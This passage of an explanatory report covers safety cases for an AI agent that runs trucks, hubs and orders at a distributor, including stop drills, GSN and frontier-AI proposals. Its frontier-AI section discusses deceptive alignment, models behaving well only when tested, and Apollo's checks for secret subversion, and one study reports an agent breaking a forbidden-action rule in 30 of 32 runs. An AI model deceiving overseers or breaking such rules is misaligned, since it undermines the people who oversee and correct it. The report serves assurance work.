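By 18:30 the distributor can undo much less. Suppose a buyer notices only then that another 8,000 units were already on their way to Hub B. The supplier no longer accepts a cancellation, so the distributor has to offset the order, perhaps by skipping its usual orders for nearly seven weeks, if the goods keep that long and there is room to store them. The trucks have arrived and many have unloaded, so the distributor leaves the trucks where they are and releases only the slots that no truck needs.

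#### Why irreversible steps go last

Imagine that the agent had placed the order first, with a supplier that allows no cancellation. If Hub B then refused the trucks, the distributor would have bought 8,000 units for a plan that it couldn't carry out. The probability of getting stuck like this depends only on the steps that follow the irreversible one. If each of the other two steps fails 5% of the time, independently of the other, the risk is:

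$$1 - 0.95^2 = 0.0975$$

That risk is nearly 10%. Placing the order last reduces it to zero, because no later step can fail. Irreversible steps should therefore come last, and steps that are likely to fail should come early. For example, trying to reserve the slots first would show that the yard is full before any truck has turned round.

A deadline can make it hard to leave the irreversible step until last. If the supplier's daily cut-off is at 14:30, waiting for sixty reroutes could delay the goods by a day. The distributor could ask the supplier to hold the stock until 17:00, which replaces an irreversible step with a reversible one. A plan with two irreversible steps is harder because only one can be last. The first should then be followed only by a step that the company can repeat until it succeeds.

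Compensating actions can also fail or do damage. The supplier's portal may be down when the agent sends a cancellation, or restoring an old dock plan may overwrite newer changes. Each compensating action therefore needs the same checks as any other action, and a person has to take over if it fails.

### Who may stop what between companies

The distributor's stop button works only on systems the distributor controls. The distributor can halt its own agent, redirect its own trucks and hold back orders it hasn't sent. It has to ask a supplier to cancel an accepted order and an outside carrier to turn a truck round. The supplier can decline new orders as far as its contract allows, but it can't switch off the distributor's agent.

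Much of this can go into the contract. Each side could name a person who answers at any hour, and both could agree how quickly that person must respond, which orders a stop covers and who pays for a late cancellation. The supplier sees the orders arrive and may notice a fault first, so it should also have the right to hold an unusual run of small orders, as well as single large ones, until the distributor confirms them.

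When the agent is stopped, the distributor also needs to tell the supplier why its orders have ceased. Otherwise the supplier's planning software could treat the missing orders as a fall in demand and cut production, and the distributor would run short a few weeks later. If an outside vendor hosts the agent, the distributor needs to be able to revoke the agent's credentials in its own systems, so that it can stop the agent without waiting for the vendor.

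### Stop drills with recorded times

Most of the times in the timing condition are guesses until someone measures them. The CASE framework calls for named roles with the right to override agents, switches for all or part of the agent fleet, and quarterly drills with recorded times. Telukunta and colleagues report, from their experience running agent platforms, that overrides, rollbacks and circuit breakers stayed useful only when staff exercised them regularly. They give no measurements, and the second-highest level of their own maturity scale requires only annual drills, so quarterly drills are a sensible but untested target.

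They also scored public descriptions of 35 company deployments and placed all of them in the lowest maturity band. This is weaker evidence about drills than it seems, because they counted anything without public evidence as absent, and few companies publish how long they take to stop an agent.

A drill at the distributor might begin with a test program that sends reroutes to twenty invented trucks. The record could look like this:

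| Minutes after the start | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | The breaker trips and blocks further reroutes |
| 6 | The dispatcher answers the alarm |
| 9 | The dispatcher revokes the agent's access |
| 11 | The fallback controller takes over the routes |
| 34 | A supplier's portal finally rejects the agent's old session |

The breaker worked well here, but the agent could have kept ordering from that supplier for 25 minutes after the dispatcher revoked its access. To prevent this, the distributor would have to shorten the portal's sessions or block the orders before they reach the portal. It should also run some drills at night and at weekends. Four drills a year are too few for a reliable average, so it should plan around the slowest time it records.

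A recovery drill can leave test data in live systems. In October 2011 Knight used test data in a weekend drill, and one of its trading desks was still using that data when the market opened on Monday. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. After a drill, someone has to confirm that the fictional trucks are out of the distributor's systems before its agent starts work again.

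## How safety cases for autonomous systems have been argued

The distributor could install every control described so far and still not know whether they are sufficient in combination. In a safety case, it would have to argue that they are and show its evidence to someone who is free to disagree.

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). Offshore oil and gas followed with regulations in 1992, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people, and the method later spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. The regulation behind safety cases mostly sets goals. The regulator requires the operator to control a hazard, choose the means and justify the choice, rather than telling the operator which valve to fit. This suits new technology, which has no detailed rules yet, but it makes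 safety depend on how carefully someone reads the argument.

Feakins and colleagues stress that a safety case should cover a system's whole life, from early design to decommissioning. A company that writes one the week before launch can use it only to justify decisions it has already made.

### Claims, arguments and evidence in one diagram

Most people who draw a safety case use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). In 2014, about three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this form. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, describe its main elements, which the distributor might use like this:

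| Element | Shape | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim that is true or false | The agent does not overfill the yard at Hub B |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | The argument that links smaller claims to a larger one | Deal with each way in which the yard could overfill |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to evidence | Results of 500 simulated sorter failures |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | The setting in which the claim applies | The yard has room for 40 trucks |
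| Assumption | Oval marked A | Something the argument takes as true | Outside carriers don't arrive without a booking |
| Justification | Oval marked J | The reason for a choice | The hazard analysis found no other way to overfill the yard |

A solid-headed arrow points from a goal to whatever supports it, and a hollow-headed arrow points from the goal to its context or assumptions. A small hollow diamond marks a goal or strategy that still needs work.

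Writers of safety cases can easily leave out the argument that connects evidence to a claim. The 500 simulations are weak evidence about the real yard until someone explains why the simulated failures resemble real ones. Feakins and colleagues find this fault in a published template for AI systems, which gives evidence but no argument for the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. Their own diagram also attaches evidence directly to its lowest goals, which GSN allows, so the template's fault is the missing explanation more than a missing element in the diagram.

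A safety claim depends as much on its context as on its evidence. If builders close ten of the forty places at Hub B, the unchanged simulation results no longer support the claim.

GSN also has symbols for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient. A rebutting defeater is a supported counterargument to the claim, such as a record of an afternoon when 46 trucks arrived at Hub B. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. For example, if all 500 simulations used a yard count at most a minute old, they did not test what happens when the count is forty minutes old.

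### When nobody checks the argument

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft's safety case had been completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have exposed the danger.

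BAE Systems, which prepared the safety case, left about 40% of the hazards open but gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, accepted the work without properly checking it. People at all the organisations involved assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for decades. Safety engineers now use the term "paper safety" for documents like this that confirm what everyone already believes.

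Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have them written by people who knew the aircraft. He proposed calling them "risk cases" to change what their writers looked for. According to Feakins and colleagues, Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea.

Much of the difficulty in reviewing a safety case comes from its length. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues cite an air traffic control case of over 500 pages that refers to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers of such a case first have to find the argument, and many comment on the presentation instead. To prevent this, Tim Kelly, who developed much of Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), proposed a review in four stages. The reviewer works out what the argument is, checks that the diagram follows the rules of the notation, checks that the author has said enough to make the argument clear, and only then tries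 to defeat it.

The fourth stage would have mattered most for the Nimrod, and it is the hardest to automate. When Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues had four language models review cases from healthcare, cars and computing, the models found real faults, but they also reported some that did not exist and made comments too general to use. The researchers conclude that human reviewers are still necessary.

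#### Confirmation bias

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, co-author of the *STPA Handbook*, objected that people asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and tend to explain away evidence that it isn't. She recommends trying to show that the system is unsafe, as a hazard analysis does.

Defeaters partly address this problem by making the author write down doubts and respond to each one. But an author can choose weak doubts that are easy to answer. If the distributor's own project team wrote the defeaters for Hub B, it might include outdated yard counts but never think of the road outside. Defeaters work better when someone else writes them, preferably someone who gains nothing from the launch. QinetiQ's failure shows that independence doesn't help unless the reviewer has the time and determination to read the case.

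### UL 4600, AMLAS and SACE

Several guides set out what a safety case for an autonomous system should contain. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers autonomous products such as driverless cars and trucks. It requires a safety case rather than a pass mark such as a number of test miles, and it lists many topics and known pitfalls that the company has to address or justify leaving out. The case has to cover topics including sensor faults, machine learning, maintenance, cyberattacks and misuse of the vehicle.

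UL 4600 also requires an assessment by someone independent of the developers, though that person can work for the same company. After launch, the company has to track safety performance indicators, which are measurements chosen to show whether a claim in the safety case is becoming false. If the distributor claimed that drivers receive each reroute before they have to turn, it could track the share of reroutes that arrive too late, and a rise would cast doubt on the claim before anyone had an accident.

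AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), published by the University of York in 2021, deals with a single machine-learned component, such as the part of a car that recognises pedestrians. It has six stages:

1. Define what the component does in the system and which safety requirements it has to help meet.
2. Turn those requirements into ones for the component, such as how often it may miss a pedestrian at a given distance.
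3. Show that the data for training and testing suit the requirements.
4. Justify how the developers built and trained the model.
5. Verify the model against its requirements, using data it has not seen.
6. Show that it still meets them once it is part of the whole system.

The distributor would struggle with the third and fourth stages. If it rents a language model from a vendor, it probably can't inspect the training data, and the vendor trained the model for many other uses. The distributor could apply the stages to what it controls, such as its own test data and any additional training. But the safety argument would still have a gap, so the distributor would have to rely more on checks outside the model.

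SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments), which York published in 2022, applies to the whole system, and a company can use it with AMLAS. The company first describes where the system will operate and finds the scenarios that could be hazardous there. It then defines a safe way of operating and turns this into safety requirements that the design must meet. Further stages cover failures and verification.

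SACE also has a stage for operation outside the intended context, where developers have to show that the system can recognise when it is leaving the conditions they planned for and can remain safe. The distributor's agent may be close to leaving those conditions on the afternoon when Hub A's sorter fails.

Following any of these guides makes it harder to forget a subject, but it does not make a system safe or show whether the distributor's 500 simulations were realistic.

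### Driverless trucks and cars

Aurora, an American company that develops driverless trucks, published its Safety Case Framework in 2021. Its top claim is that the company's self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five branches support it:

| Branch | What Aurora has to show | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Proficient | The vehicle is acceptably safe when everything works | It merges without forcing another driver to brake |
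| Fail-safe | It is acceptably safe after a fault | It loses a sensor and stops in a safe place |
| Continuously improving | The company finds and corrects safety problems | A near miss in testing leads to a software change |
| Resilient | It is acceptably safe despite foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events | Another car hits it, or someone tampers with it |
| Trustworthy | The company itself deserves trust | Staff can report a danger without being punished |

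The last branch is unusual because it concerns the company rather than the truck. It responds directly to the Nimrod inquiry, which found that technical faults had lasted so long because of how three organisations behaved.

A complete set of branches still doesn't tell a reader how sure to be of the top claim. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure of each branch and the top claim needs all five. If the doubts are independent, the assessor should be only about 77% sure of the top claim:

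$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77$$

If the doubts overlap, the answer can be anywhere from 75% to 95%. Adding a sixth branch could lower the figure, even though it makes the case more thorough. In *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments* (2017), Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway reviewed proposed ways of calculating confidence, showed that they can give implausible results, and found little evidence that engineers could rely on them.

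One reply is to state how confident we can be in each important claim and give the reasons for doubt, which can be done in Goal Structuring Notation. The assessor can then see, for example, that one branch of the argument rests on millions of miles of driving and another on three interviews. This method doesn't produce a number for confidence in the top claim, but that is better than making one up.

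#### Waymo's approach

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, described its approach in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò and colleagues, 2023). The safety case's top claim is the absence of unreasonable risk, so the company accepts that some risk will remain and has to say how much is reasonable. Waymo divides hazards into three layers: the vehicle's architecture, including its hardware and software; the vehicle's behavior in traffic; and the service in operation, for example when a passenger leaves a door open.

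Waymo holds that it must reassess safety repeatedly because every software release changes the system. It also assesses whether its safety case is credible by checking that the argument holds and that each piece of evidence deserves the weight it is given. Much of the public evidence is a comparison of Waymo's crash rates over tens of millions of driverless miles with those of human drivers. A new system has no such record, so a company can't use this kind of evidence to justify its first launch.

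#### What outsiders could check

Both companies published the structure of their arguments, so an outsider can see whether a branch is missing. Judging the quality of the evidence is much harder, because the companies keep most of it private. Aurora has an outside safety advisory board, but Texas did not require a regulator to approve the safety case before Aurora launched driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in the spring of 2025.

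Within weeks, PACCAR, which built the trucks, asked for a person back in the driver's seat because the trucks contained prototype parts. Aurora agreed but said that safe operation did not require it. Both positions may have been reasonable, since Aurora was defending its safety case and PACCAR had its own responsibility for the parts. The dispute shows that a finished safety case doesn't bind everyone who has a stake in the system.

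### Frontier AI

Developers of the most capable AI models began to adopt safety cases around 2024. Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older tradition of safety engineering, argue that AI researchers have taken the term from that field but left out much of its method.

Feakins and colleagues' main complaint is that many of the AI proposals leave the safety argument until the model is finished. Developers then test it for dangerous abilities and argue that it is safe to release because the tests found nothing serious. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe to fly because of design decisions made over years. Engineers also test what happens when a bird hits an engine, but that test is one piece of evidence among many.

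The comparison is fair up to a point. An engine designer can calculate how thick a blade must be, but nobody can yet calculate which training data will keep a language model within a spending limit, so AI safety has to rely more on testing. The software around a model is still ordinary engineering, and the distributor can design a spending cap properly from the start.

An influential 2024 proposal by Clymer and colleagues covers only catastrophes, which it defines as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues also question this limit, asking whether a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only once the damage reaches that level. Under such a threshold, the safety case would leave out every harm the distributor's agent is likely to cause, including a fire in Hub B.

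#### A rebuilt safety case

Feakins and colleagues sketch their alternative in GSN. Their top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact, and they support it by addressing two example hazards. One is that the model helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing different goals. For each hazard, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

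In outline, the argument about the weapons hazard starts with a model that has learned dangerous facts from training data too large to clean completely. Developers can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but this training is imperfect and can make the model more likely to flatter its users. They add further safeguards, and a named person, the risk owner, decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

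British safety law requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", so a company must keep reducing it until the next improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth. This test is hard to apply to a possible catastrophe, because an enormous harm can justify almost any expense, even when the harm is very unlikely.

The sketch's evidence comes from published studies of various models, so it does not show that any particular system is safe. Its top claim also does not allow for the risk that, according to the paper, remains in every system. A claim that the risk is acceptably low would fit the rest of the argument better.

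Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks developers should publish reports on risk instead of safety cases, because arguing for a conclusion harms people's thinking. This is close to Leveson's objection. Feakins and colleagues reply that a properly made safety case already collects evidence about risk throughout development. Their reply addresses the objection to the method, but not the concern about what companies will do with it when a launch date is near.

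#### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

A developer can also need a safety case before its model is finished. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, states that developers should need structured safety documents to continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and a grader rewards the better ones. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

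The technical part covers training, containment and monitoring. For example, developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating and should keep tamper-proof records of what agents did. They should also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and block the run if this passes a set threshold. This addresses an undercutting defeater, because good test results would not show that a model is safe if it behaves well only during tests.

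The organisational part responds more directly to the old objections. As 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, reports for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn:

- Another team member writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the safety case and gives a separate assessment of the risk. The training team has to respond to it.
- Senior leaders then review the case, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run.
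- Auditors get enough access to check whether the case is valid.
- If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, a prepared plan pauses every affected run.

The dissent report is the most useful idea here for the distributor, and it would take perhaps a few days of one person's time. Its value depends largely on who writes it. A colleague whose bonus depends on the launch would be a poor choice. A dock supervisor from Hub B might think of problems that no engineer would.

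The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only this stage of training, not how OpenAI or its customers use the finished model. A distributor therefore could not cite such a case as proof that its ordering agent is safe. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi thought the proposal would be far ahead of current practice if OpenAI carried it out in full, but was unsure it would be enough.

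By November, OpenAI was describing safety cases as a process it had introduced. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release to customers. The company relies most on isolation and monitoring during training, when it knows least about the model's behaviour. As the model gains access to more systems, safety has to depend more on the model's good behaviour and the controls around it.

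On 16 November OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will test four claims about whether models could secretly work against their developers:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, someone would be able to detect it.

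These would make sensible branches of a safety case. The fourth matters to the other three because a clean record of internal use is much weaker evidence if monitors can't detect such reasoning.

Apollo will send a team of six for four months and publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. The blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but argues that these terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. The assessors will still see much more than outsiders can see of Aurora's or Waymo's evidence.

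### Agents inside companies

The 2026 proposals for business agents mostly concern proof that a particular action was under control. CAGE-1, Sure's evaluation framework, is the most detailed. A company scores its agent on twelve dimensions, including authority, tool safety, human oversight and behaviour after a failure. The central test is whether the company can prove that it had control before an action took effect. Sure distinguishes this from ordinary record-keeping, which can document a bad payment perfectly without preventing it.

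The proof has to answer seven questions. For the order that the agent proposes when Hub A's sorter fails, the answers could look like this:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What did the agent attempt? | An order for 8,000 units at $25 each |
| What authority existed? | The agent may prepare the order, but only a buyer may approve it |
| Which condition passed or failed? | The record contained no buyer's approval |
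| What did the software do? | It held the order and asked a buyer |
| What did not take effect? | The prepared order, which the supplier never received |
| What proves this? | A receipt with the identity, authority, policy version, order details, decision and time |
| What happens if someone replays the request? | The software holds it again, but sends it once a buyer has approved |

The replay is a good test because it shows whether the missing approval stopped the order. The distributor would have to run it on a copy of its systems, because a successful replay on the live systems would buy 8,000 units.

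Each dimension gets a level from 0 to 4. At level 1 the control depends on people, at level 3 software enforces it, and at level 4 the company also monitors the control, keeps evidence and can replay decisions. Sure calls for level 3 or 4 on every high-risk dimension before an agent goes live. The company then records whether it approves, restricts or rejects the agent.

A high level does not show that a control works well. A classifier that misses 17% of harmful actions could run on every action, leave perfect records and score a 4. The receipts also describe only one action at a time. Sure and *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) both recognise that valid parts can combine into something harmful, but sixty reroutes to Hub B could still block a road even if each had a valid receipt. The distributor would need an additional claim about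 the total.

#### Whether anyone has tried them

Sure invented his cases, which he describes as illustrative, and assigned the scores himself. In one, an agent that pays suppliers rises to level 4 on six of seven dimensions once the company adds the controls. The table for this case has a column headed "Observed difference", even though the case is hypothetical. Sure suggests testing the framework on three to five agents, with deliberate faults such as outdated data and missing approvals, which would be a reasonable start.

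Two other proposals have come closer to real use. Sohail and Haider put their contracts for each action into a business application that serves several client companies, but their results come from 25 test scenarios, not daily use. *Beyond Autonomy* (2026) reports a deployment on a similar commercial platform. Its design adjusts the amount of checking to the task, because running every check on simple queries can multiply the cost of using the model by three to five without a matching gain in safety. The paper claims that this design guarantees good governance, but a deployment can show only that the design runs and what it costs, not that it blocks every harmful action.

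None of these is a full safety case, because none contains an argument from a list of hazards to the claim that an agent is acceptably safe in a particular company. They could supply evidence for such an argument, as could the Runtime Assurance Contracts that determine when an agent has to stop. None of them covers an agent that runs trucks, warehouses and purchasing together. Companies may have written safety cases for such agents and kept them private, but the distributor has no obvious published example to copy.

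### What the vehicle cases can't supply

The vehicle cases depend on three things that an orchestration agent mostly lacks, so Aurora's five branches are a less natural starting point for [the distributor's own safety case](#a-worked-safety-case-and-the-evidence-it-needs) than they seem.

#### A bounded operating domain

A driverless truck company can say where its truck may drive, at what speed and in what weather. Aurora began on one route, in daylight and good weather, and added night driving later. If heavy rain starts, the truck can detect it and pull over.

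The distributor can set some boundaries of this kind by restricting the agent to six hubs, a list of approved suppliers and orders below a certain size. But much of what the agent responds to can't be bounded this way. A supplier may change what "confirmed" means on its portal, or two hubs may close on the same day for unrelated reasons, and the agent has no equivalent of a rain sensor to warn it that it has left familiar conditions. Stopping is also less safe for the distributor's network than for a single truck, which can wait on the hard shoulder.

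#### Physical failure models

Engineers know roughly how brakes wear and how far a loaded truck travels before it stops. They can disconnect a sensor on a test track and watch what happens. Part of the evidence that a truck is fail-safe therefore comes from physics and from failure rates for parts.

A language model has no wear rate from which to predict when it will misread a manager's request. It may handle the same request correctly ninety-nine times and then order from the wrong supplier. Driverless vehicles have some of the same problem, because they also rely on machine learning to recognise what is around them. But their developers can simulate a collision fairly well, whereas anyone simulating 120 suppliers has to guess how people and other companies' software will react. The distributor can still test simpler faults directly, for example by feeding the agent an old yard count.

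#### One responsible operator

The company that runs a driverless truck usually decides when the truck drives, what software it uses and when it stops. PACCAR's request shows that the company doesn't have complete control over these decisions, but in that case only two companies had to agree.

Many more organisations can change the distributor's system. The model's vendor can update the model, an outside carrier can replace its dispatch software, and a supplier can start using its own ordering agent. Any of these changes could make an assumption in the safety case false without anyone at the distributor noticing. The case therefore needs to name an owner for each such assumption, and the contracts need to require these organisations to give notice of changes.

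Contracts can't settle who should accept the remaining risk. In the approach that Feakins and colleagues describe, a risk owner decides whether that risk is tolerable. If the distributor's agent orders erratically, the distributor can accept the risk quite cheaply, because much of the cost falls on a supplier that made stock for orders that never came.

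## A worked safety case and the evidence it needs

The distributor has to build its own safety case because there is no obvious published example to copy. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worked through one for RobotCorp, a fictional robot maker that wants an AI coding agent to write code for its products. They found that working out the argument changed the system and the decision as well as the document. They also point out that a company like RobotCorp would benefit from a safety case for the AI model itself, but that developers don't currently supply one, a problem the distributor shares.

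### The top claim and its branches

The top claim could be: *the agent is acceptably safe to act without approval of each action, at the distributor's six hubs and within its authority limits.*

*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) defines the system under assessment by its model and settings, prompt, policy documents, tools, permissions and environment. Changing any of these may change what the agent does. The distributor should therefore list all six beside the claim, including the model's version number. The environment here is the distributor's trucks, hubs and suppliers.

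The safety case should define "acceptably" with a number where possible. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a review of 112 studies, found that safety cases often include the claim that a system is no worse than a baseline, without a threshold or evidence that the baseline was safe. The distributor could require that, per 1,000 reroutes, the agent put no more drivers over their legal hours than the dispatchers did in the previous two years. This works only if the distributor knows the dispatchers' rate and finds it tolerable.

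The case then splits by hazard. The first five come from the [hazard analysis](#how-an-unreviewed-action-causes-harm), and the last is the one that a badly timed stop can create:

| Hazard | Claim | Main evidence | Strongest defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| A driver on the road who should be resting | No reroute puts a driver over the legal hours | Tests of the hours check, past trip times | A traffic jam forms after the check |
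| An overfull yard | Trucks parked at a hub or heading there never exceed its places | Reservation records, stress tests | Outside carriers arrive without a booking |
| Incompatible chemicals side by side | The agent moves chlorine only to bays on a fixed list | Attempts to use other bays | A wrong hazard class lets solvent into the next bay |
| A person in a robot's path | The robot stops for people, whatever the agent commands | Tests of the robot's own sensor | A pallet hides the person from the sensor |
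| More stock on order than the company can use | Orders stay within the caps and the stock limit | Cap tests, repeated simulated runs | The stock record omits goods on the way |
| Trucks and orders with nothing in control after a stop | The fallback takes over in time | Timed stop drills | Every drill took place on a quiet day |

The chlorine and robot claims are the easiest to defend because they barely depend on the agent's judgement. A fixed list of bays works the same way whether or not the agent has misread its goal. The ordering claim is much harder to defend because it also depends on how suppliers and their agents respond.

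### One branch, from a tired driver to the test records

Five smaller claims support the claim about drivers' hours:

1. Every reroute goes through the [hours check](#checks-on-each-action-before-it-executes).
2. The check applies the legal limits correctly.
3. It uses a driver's log that is at most five minutes old.
4. The trip takes at most half an hour longer than the estimate.
5. A driver who can't legally reach any hub gets a safe place to rest.

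For the second and third claims, the evidence is a set of test records. The check works out the time left under the 11-hour and 14-hour limits, and allows a two-hour reroute only if at least 2.5 hours are left. The records might look like this:

| Driving time | Time since coming on duty | Time left | Expected result | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 h | 10 h | 3 h | Allow | Allowed |
| 8.9 h | 11 h | 2.1 h | Refuse, because the margin is too small | Refused |
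| 9.5 h | 12 h | 1.5 h | Refuse | Refused |
| 6 h | 12.25 h | 1.75 h | Refuse | Refused |
| 8.25 h, in a log 45 minutes old | 10.5 h | 2.75 h by the old log | Fetch a new log, then refuse | Fetched, then refused |
| No log available | Unknown | Unknown | Hold and call the dispatcher | Held, dispatcher called |

All six tests pass, but the check is still wrong. The federal rules also require a half-hour break after eight hours of driving and limit duty time over seven or eight days. If the driver in the first row hasn't taken that break, the reroute is illegal, but the test still passes. The tests and the software are based on the same incomplete reading of the law. Huang had a similar problem when a second program matched the first on every verdict for 20 rules because both used the same interpretation of them. Someone who knows the regulations has to review the distributor's rule table separately.

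#### The traffic jam

The fourth claim has the strongest defeater. Suppose one rerouted driver in ten has almost nothing to spare beyond the half-hour margin, and 3% of trips on the road to Hub B run more than half an hour late. Diverting sixty trucks would then put 0.18 drivers over the limit on average. But the trucks share a road, so the violations would probably happen together, with six drivers going over the limit on the same afternoon in about one of every 33 diversions.

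The legal exception for adverse driving conditions might apply to an unexpected accident but wouldn't apply to ordinary rush-hour traffic, even though both leave the driver equally tired.

Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, propose a standard record for doubts like this one. They drew 16 things worth recording from 46 papers and arranged them under what, who, when, where, why and how. A shortened card for the traffic jam could read:

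| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What? | A jam forms after the check has allowed a reroute |
| Who raised it? | A night dispatcher |
| When? | During a replay of last winter's closure of Hub A, with version 1.4 of the check |
| Where does it apply? | Trips of more than an hour, mainly to Hub B |
| Why does it matter? | Several tired drivers could be on the same road |
| How does the company respond? | It rechecks each trip every ten minutes and reserves parking along the route |
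| What risk remains? | One stretch of road has no truck parking for forty minutes |
| What reopens the question? | A driver finishes over the limit, or the company changes its source of travel times |

The card records why the ten-minute recheck is there, so a later engineer is less likely to remove it to save computing time. Gohar and colleagues have tried the cards on two example systems but not yet with users, so nobody knows whether the cards help reviewers find more faults.

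#### What the evidence establishes

Huang's ledger sorts each requirement by what the evidence has achieved. A requirement is established if the evidence meets a standard set in advance. It is addressed but not established if the company has a suitable method but the result falls short, and unaddressed if no method in use could settle it. For the five smaller claims, the ledger might look like this:

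| Smaller claim | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Every reroute goes through the check | Established | The agent's credential works only at the gateway, and every changed destination matches a check |
| The check applies the limits correctly | Addressed, not established | It omits the break and the weekly limit |
| The log is recent | Established for this version | The check refuses or refreshes older logs |
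| The trip fits the estimate | Addressed, not established | Some past trips ran more than half an hour over |
| A stranded driver gets a place to rest | Unaddressed | Nothing yet looks for drivers without a destination |

Huang points out that a gate can only refuse commands, so the last row needs a different kind of control. The distributor could add a timer that alerts the dispatcher whenever a driver has less than an hour left and nowhere to stop.

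Huang tried the ledger on 456 recorded runs of a customer service agent for a phone company. One rule barred the agent from restoring a line after seeing that the line's contract had ended. The rule applied in 32 runs, and the agent broke it in 30. The benchmark scored 22 of those 30 runs as successes because it checked only the outcome. The distributor would make the same mistake if it treated on-time unloading as evidence that drivers stayed within their hours.

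When Huang replayed the 30 forbidden commands through a gate, it rejected them all. The rule therefore holds for a system with the gate if every command goes through it, but not for the system without one. The replay doesn't show what the agent would have done after a refusal. No method found a fault in 49 of the 456 runs, but Huang doesn't count this as proof of compliance because a fault could lie outside what the methods checked.

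### What each stage of testing can establish

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends moving from offline tests and simulation to shadow running and then a limited release, with full deployment only after the company has tested its monitoring and rollback. Each stage can answer something that the stage before it can't:

| Stage | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
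| Replay of past disruptions | Whether the agent and its checks handle known situations | How events would have unfolded after a different decision |
| Simulation with extreme events | Which combinations of events break the plan | Anything missing from the simulation |
| Shadow running | Whether the agent copes with live data and timing | How drivers, suppliers and other systems react |
| Limited release | How they react to a few real actions | What happens at full scale or in a rare crisis |

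#### Replay

In a replay, the agent receives the data from a past disruption in the order it arrived, including late and wrong readings. The recording stops being realistic once the agent acts differently from the dispatcher. If the dispatcher sent 20 trucks to Hub C and the agent sends them to Hub B, the recorded yard count at Hub B is too low by up to 20.

The distributor should also keep some disruptions back for a final test, because engineers who fix a rule after each failed replay will eventually pass every replay. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) found that a set of fixed rules for screening agents' actions missed 6.1% of harmful actions in a collection that developers had already used to patch the rules, and 52.9% in a collection from areas the rules didn't target. Some of the gap comes from the change of subject, but the distributor's rules would face a similar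 change when a new kind of disruption occurred.

#### Simulation with extreme events

An ordinary simulation measures how a plan does on average. Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Assured Autonomy*, argue that autonomous operations should also pass tests against the worst plausible conditions:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\,[C(\theta, x)]$$

Here *θ* is the policy the company chooses, *x* represents events such as delays and closures, and *C* is the resulting loss. *P* is a probability distribution over those events, and 𝒫 is the set of distributions the company considers plausible. The formula selects the policy with the smallest loss under the worst distribution in 𝒫.

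Their protocol has six steps. For the yard at Hub B, with its 40 places, they might go like this:

1. Define what must always hold and what counts as a loss. The yard must never contain more than 40 trucks.
2. List how conditions could change. Here, the agent could send trucks between two checks, and outside carriers could arrive without a booking.
3. Choose a way to describe the range of changes, such as a maximum for each.
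4. Set the size of the range from past bad periods. Suppose the worst afternoon brought six trucks without bookings.
5. Decide how much ordinary performance to give up for safety.
6. Connect alarms to the limits assumed in the test.

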